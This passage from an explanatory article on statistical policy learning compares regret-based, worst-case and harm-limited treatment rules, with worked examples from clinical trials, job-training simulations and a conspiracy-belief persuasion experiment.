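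The regret rule would treat everyone, because the largest regret from doing so is 0.125 (the average of 0.1 and 0.15), while the largest regret from treating no one is 0.15 (the average of 0.3 and zero).

This result depends on comparing the hospital with an oracle that can treat the two halves differently, as both D'Adamo and Ben-Michael and colleagues do when they define regret. If the oracle also had to treat everyone or no one, the largest regret would be 0.125 for treating everyone and 0.075 for treating no one, so the hospital would treat no one. D'Adamo mentions this alternative but prefers the unrestricted oracle because it makes the calculations much easier. When a rule has to be simple enough to print on a card, someone has to decide whether the oracle should be equally simple. When there are more than two actions, the comparison also depends on which ones are available.

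### What the boldness costs

The regret rule may act even if the ratio of benefit to harm falls below the designer's chosen minimum in some compatible model. At λ = 2, a doctor wants at least three patients saved for each one killed. The regret rule accepts the treatment in the running example, although the ratio may be only 2.5. The rule still accepts it at λ = 3, when the doctor wants a ratio of at least four.

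The regret rule gives a weaker guarantee than the worst-case rule. It acts only when p1 − p0 is at least half of λH_high, so every compatible model has at least 1 + λ/2 units of benefit for each unit of harm. A designer with λ = 9 wants a ratio of 10 but is guaranteed only 5.5. Doubling λ would restore the original guarantee, but with trial data alone the regret rule would then make the same choices as the worst-case rule.

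The choice between the regret rule and the worst-case rule depends on what λ represents. If λ is a minimum ratio that a hospital has promised its patients, only the worst-case rule guarantees it. If λ expresses how much worse it is to kill a patient than to fail to save one, there is a good argument for the regret rule. Manski (2009), in *Diversified Policy Choice with Partial Knowledge of Policy Effectiveness*, criticises the common practice of placing the burden of proof on a new treatment. He sees no intrinsic reason to weigh the mistake of adopting a worse treatment more heavily than the mistake of rejecting a better one. A harm-averse doctor does have a reason, but λ already accounts for it, and the worst-case rule adds more caution by assuming the most harmful coupling.

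### Treating a share of patients at random

A hospital can reduce its largest regret further by treating only some of its patients and choosing them at random. Suppose that the net value of treating runs from −a to b, with a and b both positive, and that the hospital treats a share q of patients. If the net value is −a, the oracle would treat no one, so the hospital's regret is aq. If the net value is b, the oracle would treat everyone, so the regret is b(1 − q). Treating more patients raises the first amount and lowers the second, so the larger of the two is smallest when they are equal. This gives

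q = b/(a + b),

with a largest regret of ab/(a + b). Cui proves that this is always below the largest regret of any rule that doesn't randomise.

In the running example at λ = 2, a is 0.1 and b is 0.3, so the hospital treats 75% of patients. Its largest regret is 0.075, compared with 0.1 for treating everyone and 0.3 for treating no one. At other values of λ, the three rules treat the following shares of patients:

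| λ | Worst-case rule | Regret rule without randomising | Regret rule with randomising |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| 2 | 0% | 100% | 75% |
| 4 | 0% | 0% | 37.5% |
| 9 | 0% | 0% | 16.7% |

If H_low is zero, the share simplifies to (p1 − p0)/(λH_high), up to a maximum of 100%. The randomised rule therefore treats some patients whenever the average effect is positive, however large λ is. It provides no useful guarantee about the ratio of benefit to harm, because randomising doesn't change that ratio among the patients who are treated. At λ = 9, it gives one patient in six a treatment that may save only 2.5 patients for each one it kills, when the doctor wanted ten. The rule does limit total harm. When it treats only some patients, the treatment harms at most (p1 − p0)/λ of all patients, or 15% in the running example at λ = 2.

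These shares assume that the success rates are known exactly. Montiel Olea and colleagues study the case where they are not, using the example of a policymaker who has estimates of a policy's effect in other countries. They assume that the effect at home differs from the effect in the most similar country by at most a known amount. If that amount is less than about 1.25 times the standard error of that country's estimate, the best rule adopts the policy whenever a weighted sum of the estimates is positive, and doesn't randomise. One interpretation is that sampling error already makes the decision partly random.

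If the possible difference is larger, infinitely many rules minimise the largest regret, and none of them uses a simple cut-off for the estimates. These rules can lead to different policies. In one illustration by Montiel Olea and colleagues, when the estimated effect is 20, everyone gets the policy under one rule and about 92% of people get it under another. They recommend the rule that randomises least often. In this example, it randomises only if the estimated range for the effect at home includes zero.

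### Whether a lottery over patients is acceptable

The standard argument for randomising comes from Manski, who imagines a new disease called x-pox that kills everyone who goes untreated. There are two treatments, but only one works, nobody knows which, and taking both is fatal. A health agency can give everyone the same treatment, in which case everybody lives or everybody dies. It can also give each treatment to half the population, so that exactly half survive. Manski thinks one can reasonably argue for either choice. He compares the second to investing in both stocks and bonds, and does so again in *The value of variation in clinical practice under uncertainty*, an article for a general audience.

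An obvious objection is that a lottery treats equal people unequally. Everyone has the same chance of receiving a treatment before the draw, but only some people receive it, so Manski distinguishes equality before the draw from equality afterwards. He notes that democratic societies usually insist on equality afterwards, as in tax law, but accept random tax audits, airport screening, jury service and draft lotteries. He concedes that governments did not introduce these to cope with uncertainty about what works, and that a society may prefer equal treatment even if it loses the benefits of spreading its risks. His later chapter on the subject, *Diversified Treatment under Ambiguity* (2025), still discusses that preference as a "deontological issue", a question of what is right regardless of the consequences.

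Randomised trials are his closest precedent. Medical ethics allows them only under clinical equipoise, when nobody yet knows which treatment is better. In the running example, however, the trial has already shown that treatment raises survival. A doctor is unsure whether treating is better only after adding a large penalty for harm, and an ethics committee might not accept that as equipoise.

With 1,000 patients and λ = 2, the lottery treats 750 of them and withholds treatment from 250. About 75 more patients die than if everyone were treated, whatever the coupling. Under the most harmful coupling, the treatment would have killed 50 of the 250 untreated patients and saved 125. Each killing counts three times as much as a failure to save, so by the doctor's standard the lottery prevents a loss of 150 and causes a loss of 125. If the treatment harms nobody, the lottery still causes about 75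 more deaths but prevents no killings.

Manski's second argument is that a lottery also serves as an experiment. In his example, students in a school district complete an average of 2.7 years of high school. The district considers adding a summer programme and at first knows only that the average with the programme will be between 0 and 4 years. Using the formula, it gives the programme to 32.5% of students. As results come in, the range narrows, and the share rises to 40%, 50%, 70% and finally 100%. Each year group gets the allocation that is best by the regret criterion, given the evidence at the time.

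This argument fails for harm. The school district can observe the average outcome it is uncertain about by trying the programme, but the hospital is uncertain about the coupling, which lotteries do not reveal. The range of harm would be just as wide after ten years of lotteries, so the hospital would have to withhold the treatment from a quarter of its patients indefinitely.

A lottery does offer some protection against selective evidence. *Identification Design* (2025) considers someone who controls what evidence a decision-maker sees. In models of treatment effects, this person can lead a regret minimiser to choose any action, but only if the decision-maker may not randomise. For example, at λ = 2.5, a manufacturer who withheld the survey of patients' choices described above would change a hospital's decision from treating no one to treating everyone. If the hospital randomised, withholding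 the survey would raise the share treated only from 20% to 60%.

Montiel Olea and colleagues expect some policymakers to resist randomising because of its cost or because it seems unfair afterwards, so they look for the rule that randomises least. A rule could get the same result without an open lottery by using irrelevant details of the data as a source of randomness, but they warn against such rules, calling them "unattractive and unnatural".

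Cui points out that the randomised rule can give patients with identical records different recommendations, and suggests asking each person beforehand how they want to deal with uncertainty. Someone who wanted to limit their largest regret could choose the randomised rule, while others could choose the worst-case rule or a more optimistic one. But a single patient either gets the treatment or doesn't, so an individual can't spread this kind of risk as a community can, a point Manski makes about x-pox.

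A hospital could also let patients choose the treatment itself. In *Policy Learning under Unobserved Confounding*, Jin, Xu and colleagues (2025) consider this option for cases where the range of a treatment's effect is too wide to justify assigning it, because people may know things about themselves that the data do not contain. Mueller and Pearl's invented drug shows that letting patients choose can raise or lower survival compared with a lottery. If a lottery gave the drug to 75% of patients, 42% of both men and women would survive. When patients choose for themselves, 70% of men and 40% of women survive.

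## Maximising benefit under a limit on worst-case harm

The rules so far all need a value for λ. Few hospital managers could say whether harming one patient should count twice or five times as much as saving another, but they might be able to say that a new policy should harm no more than 2% of patients. With a harm limit B, the manager chooses the policy with the best average outcome among those whose worst-case harm is at most B. Worst-case harm is still H_high, but now averaged over the whole population, including people who stay on the default.

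In the running example, each treatment could harm up to 20% of the people who take it. With a limit of 5%, the hospital can treat only 25% of its patients. If it picks them at random, survival rises from 50% to 57.5%. A limit of 15% lets it treat 75% of patients, which is the same lottery as under the regret rule at λ = 2. A limit of 20% or more has no effect, because the hospital can treat everyone.

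### Ranking groups by benefit per unit of harm

A hospital that can tell groups of patients apart has to decide which groups to treat first. Let w be a group's share of the population, e the average effect of treatment in the group, H the largest share of the group that treatment could harm, and q the share of the group that the hospital treats. The hospital's problem is to

maximise the sum of w × q × e over all groups,

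while keeping the sum of w × q × H at or below B.

Mathematicians call this a continuous knapsack problem. Someone filling a bag that can hold only a certain weight of flour, sugar and spices should start with whatever is worth most per kilogram. Here the average effect is the value and worst-case harm is the weight, so each group has a priority score of

e / H.

Suppose a policy treats some people in a group with a score of 2 but leaves out people in a group with a score of 5. Treating fewer people in the first group, until worst-case harm falls by one unit, loses two units of benefit. Treating more people in the second group, until harm rises back to its earlier level, gains five. A policy that leaves out people with a higher score while treating people with a lower one therefore can't be the best. Scauda and colleagues prove that the best policy treats everyone above a cut-off score, no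 one below it, and a random share of any group exactly at the cut-off. They trace the argument to the Neyman–Pearson lemma of 1933, which statisticians normally use to design hypothesis tests.

In the earlier example, treatment does not change average survival in mild cases, so their score is 0. It raises survival by 60 percentage points in severe cases and could harm 10% of them, so their score is 6. With a limit of 2%, the hospital can treat 40% of severe cases, which raises overall survival by 12 points. A hospital that knew only the pooled rates could treat 10% of its patients and would gain 3 points.

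Groups that treatment cannot harm, such as the women in Mueller and Pearl's example, get priority because treating them adds nothing to the worst-case harm.

Scauda and colleagues' result also covers populations in which some people already receive the treatment. Harm then means doing worse than on one's current treatment, so withdrawing treatment can also cause harm. If a treatment lowers the average outcome in a group, the score for withdrawing it is the average gain from withdrawal divided by the largest share of people it could harm. With two actions, the ranking is valid under any assumption about the coupling, as long as the coupling in one group doesn't restrict the coupling in another.

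### The penalty as the price of the limit

A group scores above a cut-off of λ if its average effect is greater than λH. This is also the worst-case rule's condition for treatment, so a harm limit leads to the same choices as that rule with a particular λ, except that it may treat only part of the group at the cut-off. The designer sets the limit, which together with the data determines λ.

This λ is the extra benefit from permitting one more unit of harm. In the example with severe cases, λ is 6 because raising the limit from 2% to 3% lets the hospital treat another 20% of severe cases, which adds 6 points to overall survival. Once the limit reaches 5%, the hospital can treat all severe cases, and λ falls to zero because treating mild cases would bring no benefit.

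Wu, Jiang and Luo derive the same relationship in *Safe Individualized Treatment Rules with Controllable Harm Rates*, for the case where the true harm in each group is known. They argue that a limit is easier to interpret than a pair of weights on benefit and harm, because a doctor can't tell from a weight how many patients the policy will harm. They suggest trying several weights, calculating the harm each would permit and choosing from the results. Someone who prefers to set a limit can also use these results to avoid one so loose that it changes nothing or so strict that it rules out treatment altogether.

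The *Supplement to “Policy Learning with Asymmetric Counterfactual Utilities”* considers a variant that minimises the share of people who miss out on a useful treatment, subject to one limit on the share given a harmful treatment and another on the number treated. The weight on harm is then 1 + λ instead of λ, because this variant measures benefit by the number of people helped, without subtracting those harmed. The supplement also shows that no such pair of limits reproduces regret against the oracle rule, because that regret depends on the unknown coupling in a different way.

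A limit suits a decision-maker who is responsible for a whole population and has to defend the total harm, such as an agency running a vaccination programme. The agency can also compare the limit with other risks the public accepts. A weight is better suited to a doctor who sees patients one at a time, because under a limit, a patient's treatment depends on who the other patients are. Suppose three hospitals each set a limit of 2%, and severe cases make up 20% of patients at the first, 50% at the second and 100% at the third. The first hospital can treat all of its severe cases, the second 40% of them and the third only 20%. With a weight λ below 6, all three would treat every severe case.

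### Moving straight to the best action

With three or more actions, a policy could move people to a moderately better action instead of the best one, and it is not obvious which would do less harm. Scauda and colleagues find that, under certain conditions, each person should either keep their current treatment or move directly to the action with the best average outcome in their group. They call this "leapfrogging".

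To see why, suppose a hospital moves one group of patients from an old drug to an intermediate one, and an equally large group of similar patients from the intermediate drug to the best one. It could instead move the first group straight to the best drug and leave the second group on the intermediate one. The average outcome would be the same. Harm would not increase, because a patient's loss from the direct move is never larger than the sum of the losses from the two smaller moves.

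If nobody is leaving the intermediate drug, the hospital can still do better than moving patients to it, since moving a smaller number to the best drug gives the same average gain. Suppose also that, for any given level of result, at least as many patients exceed it on the best drug as on the intermediate one. Then some compatible model has every patient doing at least as well on the best drug as on the intermediate one. In that model, moving a patient to the intermediate drug does at least as much harm as moving them to the best drug, so the worst-case harm can't be lower for the intermediate drug than for the best one.

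This argument requires three conditions. First, the measure of harm must not treat a large loss as more harmful than smaller losses that add up to the same amount. Counting the people harmed meets this condition, and so does adding up their losses, but squaring the losses does not. Second, the best action in each group must stochastically dominate the others, meaning that it is at least as likely as any other to produce a result above any given level. This is always true when outcomes are binary. Third, the designer must assume nothing about the coupling, although the result also holds under some assumptions, such as a minimum odds ratio between each action and the best one when outcomes are binary.

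Scauda and colleagues give an example of what can happen without stochastic dominance. On the current action, 70% of people score 0 and 30% score 2, for an average of 0.6. On the intermediate action, everyone scores 1. On the action with the best average, 40% score 0 and 60% score 2, for an average of 1.2.

Moving everyone to the intermediate action raises the average by 0.4, and the expected harm is 0.3 because 30% of people lose one point. Moving everyone to the best action raises the average by 0.6, but the expected harm could also be 0.6, because the 30% who now score 2 might all drop to 0. With a limit of 0.3 on expected harm, the policy could move only half of the people to the best action, for an average gain of 0.3. The intermediate action is the better choice under this limit, because it gains 0.4 and no one loses more than one point.

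For normally distributed outcomes, stochastic dominance requires the same standard deviation under every action. The priority score then ranks groups by their average effect divided by their standard deviation. If the designer assumes the same minimum correlation for every group, its value affects how many people can move but not the order in which they move.

Limits on spending do not lead to leapfrogging in the same way, because the best drug may be too expensive for the improvement it brings.

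### Two groups and three treatments

Scauda and colleagues illustrate their ranking with two groups of people and three treatments, here called A, B and C. Each combination of group and current treatment contains a sixth of the population. Treatment B works best for group 1 and treatment C for group 2, which leaves four combinations that could improve by switching:

| Group and current treatment | Success rate now | Success rate on the best treatment | Average effect | Largest possible harm | Priority score |
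|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Group 1 on A | 15% | 65% (B) | 50 points | 15% | 3.33 |
| Group 1 on C | 20% | 65% (B) | 45 points | 20% | 2.25 |
| Group 2 on A | 55% | 95% (C) | 40 points | 5% | 8 |
| Group 2 on B | 65% | 95% (C) | 30 points | 5% | 6 |

The largest possible harm is the smaller of the current success rate and the failure rate on the best treatment. It is only 5% in group 2 because treatment C rarely fails there. The average effect is larger in group 1, but so is the possible harm.

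Suppose that there are 6,000 people, 1,000 in each combination, and that the limit is 2%, or 120 people. Going down the list in order of priority score gives:

| Switch | People switched | Most people it could harm | Extra successes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Group 2 from A to C | 1,000 | 50 | 400 |
| Group 2 from B to C | 1,000 | 50 | 300 |
| Group 1 from A to B | 133 | 20 | 67 |
| Total | 2,133 | 120 | 767 |

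After the first two switches, the limit allows harm to at most 20 more people. Switching all 1,000 people in group 1 who are on A could harm 150, so the policy switches a random 13.3% of them. The overall success rate rises by 767/6,000, or about 0.128.

Someone who ranked the switches by average effect would start with group 1 on A. Switching 800 of these 1,000 people could harm up to 120, so the policy would stop there. It would gain 400 successes, raising the overall success rate by about 0.067. Ranking by the priority score gives almost twice the benefit with the same worst-case harm.

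The last group to switch has a score of 3.33, so raising the limit to allow for one more person harmed would add about 3.3 successes. Switching everyone to the best treatment for their group could harm up to 7.5% of the population, so the order in which groups switch would not matter if the limit were at or above that level.

Assuming non-negative dependence moves group 1 on A ahead of group 2 on B, with a score of 9.5 against 9.2. The same 2% limit then allows the first three switches and part of the fourth, which changes the total gain to about 0.208. If the assumption is false, this policy could harm about 4.5% of people, more than twice the limit.

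### The I-SPY2 cancer trial

Scauda and colleagues also apply their ranking to I-SPY2, a breast-cancer trial that compares many drugs with a shared control group. Patients receive the drugs before surgery, and a good outcome means that no invasive cancer remains when surgeons operate. The data cover 987 patients in ten arms, including the control, across four tumour subtypes. In 24 combinations of subtype and treatment, patients could switch to the arm with the best results for their subtype. If a combination ranks high, this suggests that a regulator should consider discontinuing it early.

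Among patients with triple-negative tumours, for example, 19% of the control group had a good outcome, compared with 66% of those who received pembrolizumab, so the average effect of pembrolizumab is about 47 percentage points. Switching from control to pembrolizumab could harm up to 19% of these patients, which gives a priority score of about 2.5. Under non-negative dependence, it could harm at most about 6.5%, and the score is about 7.

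Scauda and colleagues compare the rankings with Kendall's rank correlation, which is 1 for identical rankings and about 0 for unrelated ones. The correlation with the ordinary ranking by average effect is 0.83 under non-negative dependence and 0.61 with no assumption about the coupling. Considering harm therefore changes the order substantially, by an amount that depends on an assumption the trial can't test.

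Sampling error is also a serious problem. One combination includes only four patients. When Scauda and colleagues simulated trials of the same size, the estimated rankings recovered only about half of the true top three or top six combinations. Because the ranges for individual ranks were so wide, the researchers sorted the combinations into tiers instead, placing one above another if there was a more than 70% probability that its score was higher. Control patients with triple-negative tumours are at the top in both the ordinary ranking and the one that assumes non-negative dependence. With no assumption about dependence, three control groups share the top tier.

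Even that threshold is lenient, and the raw success rates may not be comparable because the trial assigned patients partly according to earlier results and finer biological markers, which the analysis leaves out. Scauda and colleagues present the analysis as an illustration and warn against using it as clinical advice.

### Early methods for learning a policy under a limit

In practice, designers must estimate success rates from data, and errors can lead a policy to exceed its harm limit. *Trustworthy Policy Learning under the Counterfactual No-Harm Criterion* (Li, Zheng and colleagues, 2023) presents an early method that searches for the policy with the highest estimated benefit among those whose estimated worst-case harm is below the limit. The main version assumes non-negative dependence, which also makes the upper bound on harm easier to optimise because its formula has no sudden change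 of slope.

Li and colleagues tested the method on the characteristics of 2,570 people from a study of job training, with simulated outcomes so that they knew whom training would harm. It would harm 252 people, and they set the limit at 50:

| Policy | People harmed | Net gain in good outcomes |
|---|---|---|
| No limit on harm | 114 | 584 |
| Limit, assuming non-negative dependence | 43 | 237 |
| Limit, with no assumption about the coupling | 17 | 114 |

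Both versions kept harm below the limit but gave up more than half of the gain. Under the version with no assumption, far fewer people were harmed than the limit allowed, because the simulated coupling was much milder than the worst case. The simulation generated each person's two outcomes independently given their characteristics, so non-negative dependence held by design.

Li and colleagues also simulated an advertiser that earns money whenever someone sees an advert and then buys the product, even if that person would have bought it anyway. The advertiser loses nothing when an advert puts someone off. Without a limit, its best policy harmed 251 of the 252 people it could harm. Li and colleagues leave open how to choose the limit.

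Wu, Jiang and Luo compare several ways of estimating harm. The most cautious uses the largest possible harm in every group. Another caps this figure at a high percentile of the values across groups, which can make the riskiest groups look safer than they are. A third uses an expert's estimate of the minimum correlation between outcomes. In their simulations with a 5% limit, the methods lowered harm from about 15% to about 5%, while the share of good outcomes fell from 56% to 52%. When the expert's estimate was too high, harm slightly exceeded the limit.

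Wu, Jiang and Luo also applied these methods to the intensive-care data that Ben-Michael and colleagues used. A policy based only on average effects would give a catheter to 75% of patients. With a limit of 5%, the most cautious method would give it to about 38–40%, roughly the same share as the doctors did, but to different patients. They estimate that this would improve survival and reduce harm. However, they calculated survival with the same kind of regression model that selected the patients, which favours their policy over the doctors' decisions.

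For a series of decisions about the same person, *Counterfactually Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2026) estimates the harm at each step, subtracts a penalty for it from the recorded outcome, and then applies a standard learning algorithm to the adjusted data. It proves an upper bound on the share of people harmed that holds if few decisions are close calls.

### A guarantee that does not depend on the model

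Jin and Egami (2026), in *Conformal Policy Learning with Distribution-Free Safety Guarantees*, offer a stronger guarantee for randomised experiments with binary outcomes. For a new person from the same population as the people in the experiment, the probability that their policy treats and harms that person is at most the chosen limit, for any sample size and however inaccurate the estimated success rates are.

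The method sets aside part of the experimental data. In an experiment that gives everyone an equal chance of treatment, it works as follows:

1. Use the remaining data to estimate priority scores.
2. In the data set aside, mark everyone who might be a person whom treatment harms. These are the treated people who did badly and the untreated people who did well.
3. Count the marked people whose scores are at least as high as the new person's. Add one, and divide by the number of people set aside plus one.
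4. Treat the new person if the result is no higher than the limit and the estimated average effect for people like them is positive.

With 999 people set aside and a limit of 2.5%, the policy treats the new person only if at most 24 marked people score at least as high as that person.

To see why this works, suppose first that the marks identified exactly the people whom treatment would harm. The new person and the 999 others make 1,000 people, and the new person is equally likely to be any of them. The policy can harm the new person only if they are among the 25 highest-scoring people whom treatment would harm, so the probability of harm is at most 25 in 1,000, or 2.5%. In reality, the marks also include many people whom treatment would not harm. They still include everyone it would harm, because such a person does badly if treated and well if untreated. The extra marks can only raise the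 count, which makes the policy more cautious.

Jin and Egami reduce this extra caution by using only some of the people set aside. They keep treated people from groups where treatment seems to fail less often than the default succeeds, and untreated people from all other groups. This choice matches the formula for H_high. If the estimated success rates become accurate as the sample grows, the policy approaches the best possible policy under the limit, which uses the same ranking that Scauda and colleagues derive. Poor estimates reduce the benefit, but the guarantee still holds.

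The guarantee holds on average over both the experiments that could have taken place and new people, so a policy learned from one unlucky experiment may exceed the limit. With observational data, the guarantee holds only approximately and in large samples, and it requires a correct model of either who received treatment or how outcomes depend on people's characteristics.

In simulations with a 10% limit, Jin and Egami's policies stayed within the limit, while Li and colleagues' method went well over it. Jin and Egami deliberately used the most harmful coupling, which violates the assumption of non-negative dependence.

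They also applied their method to an experiment in which ChatGPT tried to talk people out of a conspiracy theory they believed. The control group had a neutral conversation with the same system. A good outcome was a belief score below 50 afterwards. The treatment therefore harmed someone if their score would have been below 50 after the neutral conversation but was 50 or more after the persuasive one. Jin and Egami set a limit of 2.5% and tested their policy on 667 people:

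| Policy | People treated | Estimated upper bound on harm | Good outcomes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Treat no one | 0 | 0% | 10.0% |
| Treat 2.5% at random | 16 | 0.1% | 10.4% |
| Conformal policy | 605 | 2.47% | 25.4% |
| Treat everyone | 667 | 3.92% | 27.4% |

The conformal policy kept most of the benefit while bringing the estimated upper bound below the limit. But the 3.92% figure has a standard error of 1.11 points, so treating everyone might also have met the limit. The figure is also only an upper bound. Using people's characteristics lowered it from the roughly 10% that the pooled success rates alone would have given.

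### Who remains unprotected

A limit for the whole population does not protect any particular person or group, as Scauda and colleagues acknowledge. In their example with three treatments, the limit is 2%, but switching could harm 15% of the people who switch in group 1 and 5% of those who switch in group 2. The possible harm across the whole population stays at 2% because most people do not switch. Treating a random 2.5% of people would meet a limit of 2.5% even if the treatment killed all of them.

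A limit on total worst-case harm gives small groups especially little protection. In Wu and Wang's subgroups, treatment raises survival from 40% to 60% but could harm up to 40% of patients. If such a subgroup made up 1% of the population, treating all of it would add only 0.4 percentage points to worst-case harm. A hospital with room left under its limit would treat the subgroup, because the average effect is positive. Under the worst-case rule, the hospital would not treat it once λ exceeded 0.5. The weight λ guarantees a minimum ratio of benefit to harm in every group that the hospital treats, which a limit on the total does not.

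The hospital could set a separate limit for each group. Jin and Egami note that their method can do this by setting aside data from the same group as the new person. Separate limits usually reduce the total benefit. With a 2% limit for each of the two groups in the example with three treatments, the overall gain would fall from 12.8 to 11 percentage points. More of the benefit would go to group 1, where 400 people would switch instead of 133, each with the same 15% worst-case risk. Scauda and colleagues add that with several limits, a single priority score generally no longer determines who should switch.

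They compare their approach with the philosopher John Rawls's principle that inequalities should benefit the worst-off. A harm limit protects people who would lose from a change, whether or not they were badly off to begin with. In the example with three treatments, the limit leaves most of group 1 on treatments that succeed for only 15% or 20% of that group, while everyone in group 2 moves to one that succeeds for 95%.

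## Learning a rule from data and measuring what caution costs

A hospital rarely knows the success rates that the rules require, so it must estimate them for each kind of patient from records of patients, treatments and outcomes. These estimates contain errors, and they may also be biased if doctors chose whom to treat.

### From patient records to a rule

Ben-Michael and colleagues learn a rule in five steps:

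1. Split the patients at random into three parts. For each part, use the other two to fit an outcome model, which predicts a patient's chance of survival under each action, and a treatment model, which predicts the patient's chance of receiving the treatment.
2. Combine these predictions with what actually happened to the patient to get two "doubly robust" scores, one for each action.
3. Use the predicted survival rates to decide which formula for H_high applies to the patient.
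4. Weight the two scores accordingly, which gives an estimate of the worst-case value of treating the patient.
5. From a class of simple policies, choose the one that gives the highest total value among the patients it treats.

Statisticians call the first step cross-fitting. It ensures that no model makes predictions for patients whose outcomes it has already seen.

The score for treatment is

S1 = p1(x) + (Y − p1(x))/d(x) for a patient who received the treatment

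S1 = p1(x) for a patient who did not,

where p1(x) is the predicted survival rate with treatment, d(x) is the predicted chance of receiving it, and Y is the patient's outcome. The score S0 for no treatment is the same with the roles reversed. Dividing by d(x) lets treated patients stand in for similar patients who went untreated.

The scores are called doubly robust because their average is correct if either the outcome model or the treatment model is correct. Suppose that 70% of patients of a certain kind would survive on the treatment and 40% of them receive it, but the outcome model predicts 50% survival. Treated survivors then score 1.75, treated patients who die score −0.75, and untreated patients score 0.5. The average is still 0.7. If the treatment model is also wrong and predicts that 50% receive the treatment, the average is 0.66, which is off by 4 percentage points, compared with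 20 for the outcome model's prediction.

In the third step, H_high is p0 if p0 + p1 is below 1, and 1 − p1 otherwise. For a treatment that places no other burden on patients, the worst-case value of treating someone is then

S1 − (1 + λ)S0, when p0(x) + p1(x) < 1

(1 + λ)S1 − S0 − λ, when p0(x) + p1(x) ≥ 1.

Both average out to (p1 − p0) − λH_high. The regret rule also requires classifying, for each patient, whether the average effect is positive and whether the worst-case rule would treat.

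The policies in the final step might use a single cut-off or a short decision tree. A policy can also use fewer characteristics than the models do. For example, a hospital might adjust for income when it estimates a treatment's effect, but not want income to affect who gets the treatment. In that case, Ben-Michael and colleagues also calculate the harm range from the smaller set of characteristics, which may widen the range.

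### Three sources of error

Ben-Michael and colleagues prove a three-part upper limit on how much worse the learned policy can be, in its worst case, than the best policy in the same class.

The first comes from overfitting, which means choosing a policy that fits chance patterns in one dataset. It depends on the Rademacher complexity of the policy class, which measures how well the policies can match random coin flips. For common classes, this complexity falls with the square root of the sample size, so halving it takes four times as many patients. The limit also multiplies the complexity by (6 + η)/η, where every patient's chance of treatment is between η and 1 − η. That factor is 61 if η is 10% and 601 if η is 1%.

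The second part comes from errors in the outcome and treatment models. Because the scores are doubly robust, it depends only on the product of the two models' errors.

The third part comes from using the wrong formula for H_high and grows in proportion to λ, so it disappears in ordinary policy learning, where λ = 0. The regret rule needs more classifications, so its limit has extra terms, including twice the excess loss of the worst-case rule it relies on. These limits get weaker as the models get worse, unlike Jin and Egami's harm guarantee.

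More data reduces all three errors but does not reveal the coupling. In a simulation with samples of 100 to 10,000 people, Ben-Michael and colleagues compared the regret rule with the oracle. As the samples grew, the rule's true regret fell at first and then levelled off, except when harm and benefit had equal weight, when it kept falling.

### Errors where the bounds switch

Small errors in the estimated success rates matter most for people whose p0 + p1 is close to 1, where H_high switches from one formula to the other. Suppose that p0 and 1 − p1 are both 0.3 for a group, and each estimate is equally likely to be 0.25 or 0.35, independently of the other. The smaller estimate is 0.25 three times out of four, so the estimated limit on harm averages 0.275 instead of 0.3. A rule that uses this estimated limit will be less cautious than its designer intended.

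In the running example, p0 is 0.5 and 1 − p1 is 0.2, so errors of 5 points never change which is smaller, and overestimates and underestimates cancel out. The lower limit on harm has a similar problem where p0 and p1 are equal, because its true value is zero and chance errors can only push the estimate up.

One remedy is to use the predictions only to choose the formula, and then calculate its value from the scores. Kallus does this, as do Ben-Michael and colleagues. When the two formulas give similar values, choosing the wrong one then raises the estimated limit only slightly. If p0 is 0.31 and 1 − p1 is 0.29, choosing p0 overstates the limit on harm by 2 percentage points.

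The total error therefore depends on how many people are near the switch. Statisticians describe this with a margin condition, under which the share of people within a distance t of the switch is at most proportional to t^α. If people are spread fairly evenly, α is 1, and halving the largest error in the predicted success rates cuts this part of the limit to a quarter. If nobody is close to the switch, moderately good predictions are enough to classify everyone correctly.

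### Smoothing the bounds for ordered outcomes

Ordered outcomes have more of these switch points, because each limit is the largest or smallest of several expressions, one for each category. Zhang and colleagues replace the maximum with a weighted average that gives the largest values most of the weight:

smoothed maximum = Σ g_k exp(βg_k) / Σ exp(βg_k),

where g_1, g_2 and so on are the expressions. If the expressions are 0.3 and 0.2, the smoothed maximum is about 0.273 at β = 10 and almost exactly 0.3 at β = 100.

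Unlike a true maximum, this average changes gradually everywhere, so one can calculate how errors in the predicted probabilities affect it. Zhang and colleagues estimate that error from the difference between people's actual and predicted outcomes, as in the doubly robust scores, and subtract its effect. A larger β brings the average closer to the true maximum but also increases the error that remains after the correction, which is proportional to β times the square of the outcome model's error.

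The simulations tested smoothing and correction separately, using 500 to 5,000 people and adding errors of known size to the true probabilities. The policies were decision trees with at most two levels of splits. The following results, for three outcome categories and 5,000 people, show how far the learned policy's worst-case regret exceeded that of the best tree. The unit is one hundredth of the sum of the gain from helping someone and the loss from treating someone who does not benefit.

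| Typical error in the predicted probabilities | Neither | Smoothing only | Correction only | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Roughly 20 points | 11.1 | 11.1 | 9.3 | 9.3 |
| Roughly 3 points | 9.2 | 9.2 | 0.7 | 0.6 |
| Under 1 point | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.7 | 0.7 |

Almost all of the improvement comes from the correction, and smoothing alone makes hardly any difference. When the predictions are already very accurate, the correction makes the policy slightly worse, because it adds noise by dividing by the chance of treatment, which was as low as 10% for some people.

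A better estimate of regret does not always lead to a better policy. With eight categories, 1,000 people and fairly accurate predictions, smoothing and correction together reduced the typical error in estimated regret from about 24 hundredths to 4, but the learned policy's excess regret rose from 0.3 to about 1.

Zhang and colleagues also applied their method to 8,319 working people with retirement accounts from a 2022 US Census Bureau survey. The "treatment" was having an account through one's main employer, as 6,624 of them did, and the outcome was self-rated health in five categories from poor to excellent. The share of people for whom the learned policy recommends an employer's account depends heavily on how the loss from treating someone who does not benefit compares with the gain from treating someone who does:

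| Loss as a fraction of the gain | No smoothing or correction | Smoothing and correction |
|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 99.7% | 91.6% |
| 0.33 | 96.6% | 79.9% |
| 0.43 | 25.9% | 49.7% |
| 0.54 | 1.2% | 20.2% |

Few people could say whether the right fraction is a third or a half, but that choice determines whether most people get the treatment or few do. The estimation method also matters. At 0.43, one method recommends the account for twice as many people as the other. The survey can't show that employers' accounts improve health, because healthier people may be more likely to get jobs that offer them. Zhang and colleagues present the policies as hypothetical.

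### The catheterisation study

Ben-Michael and colleagues tried their method on intensive-care data about right heart catheterisation, which measures how well the heart is working. The procedure only provides information, which can lead to life-saving treatment or to unnecessary interventions. The data come from a controversial 1996 study by Connors and colleagues of 5,735 patients at five US hospitals, 2,184 of whom had the procedure within 24 hours of admission. Connors and colleagues found that catheterisation raised mortality on average.

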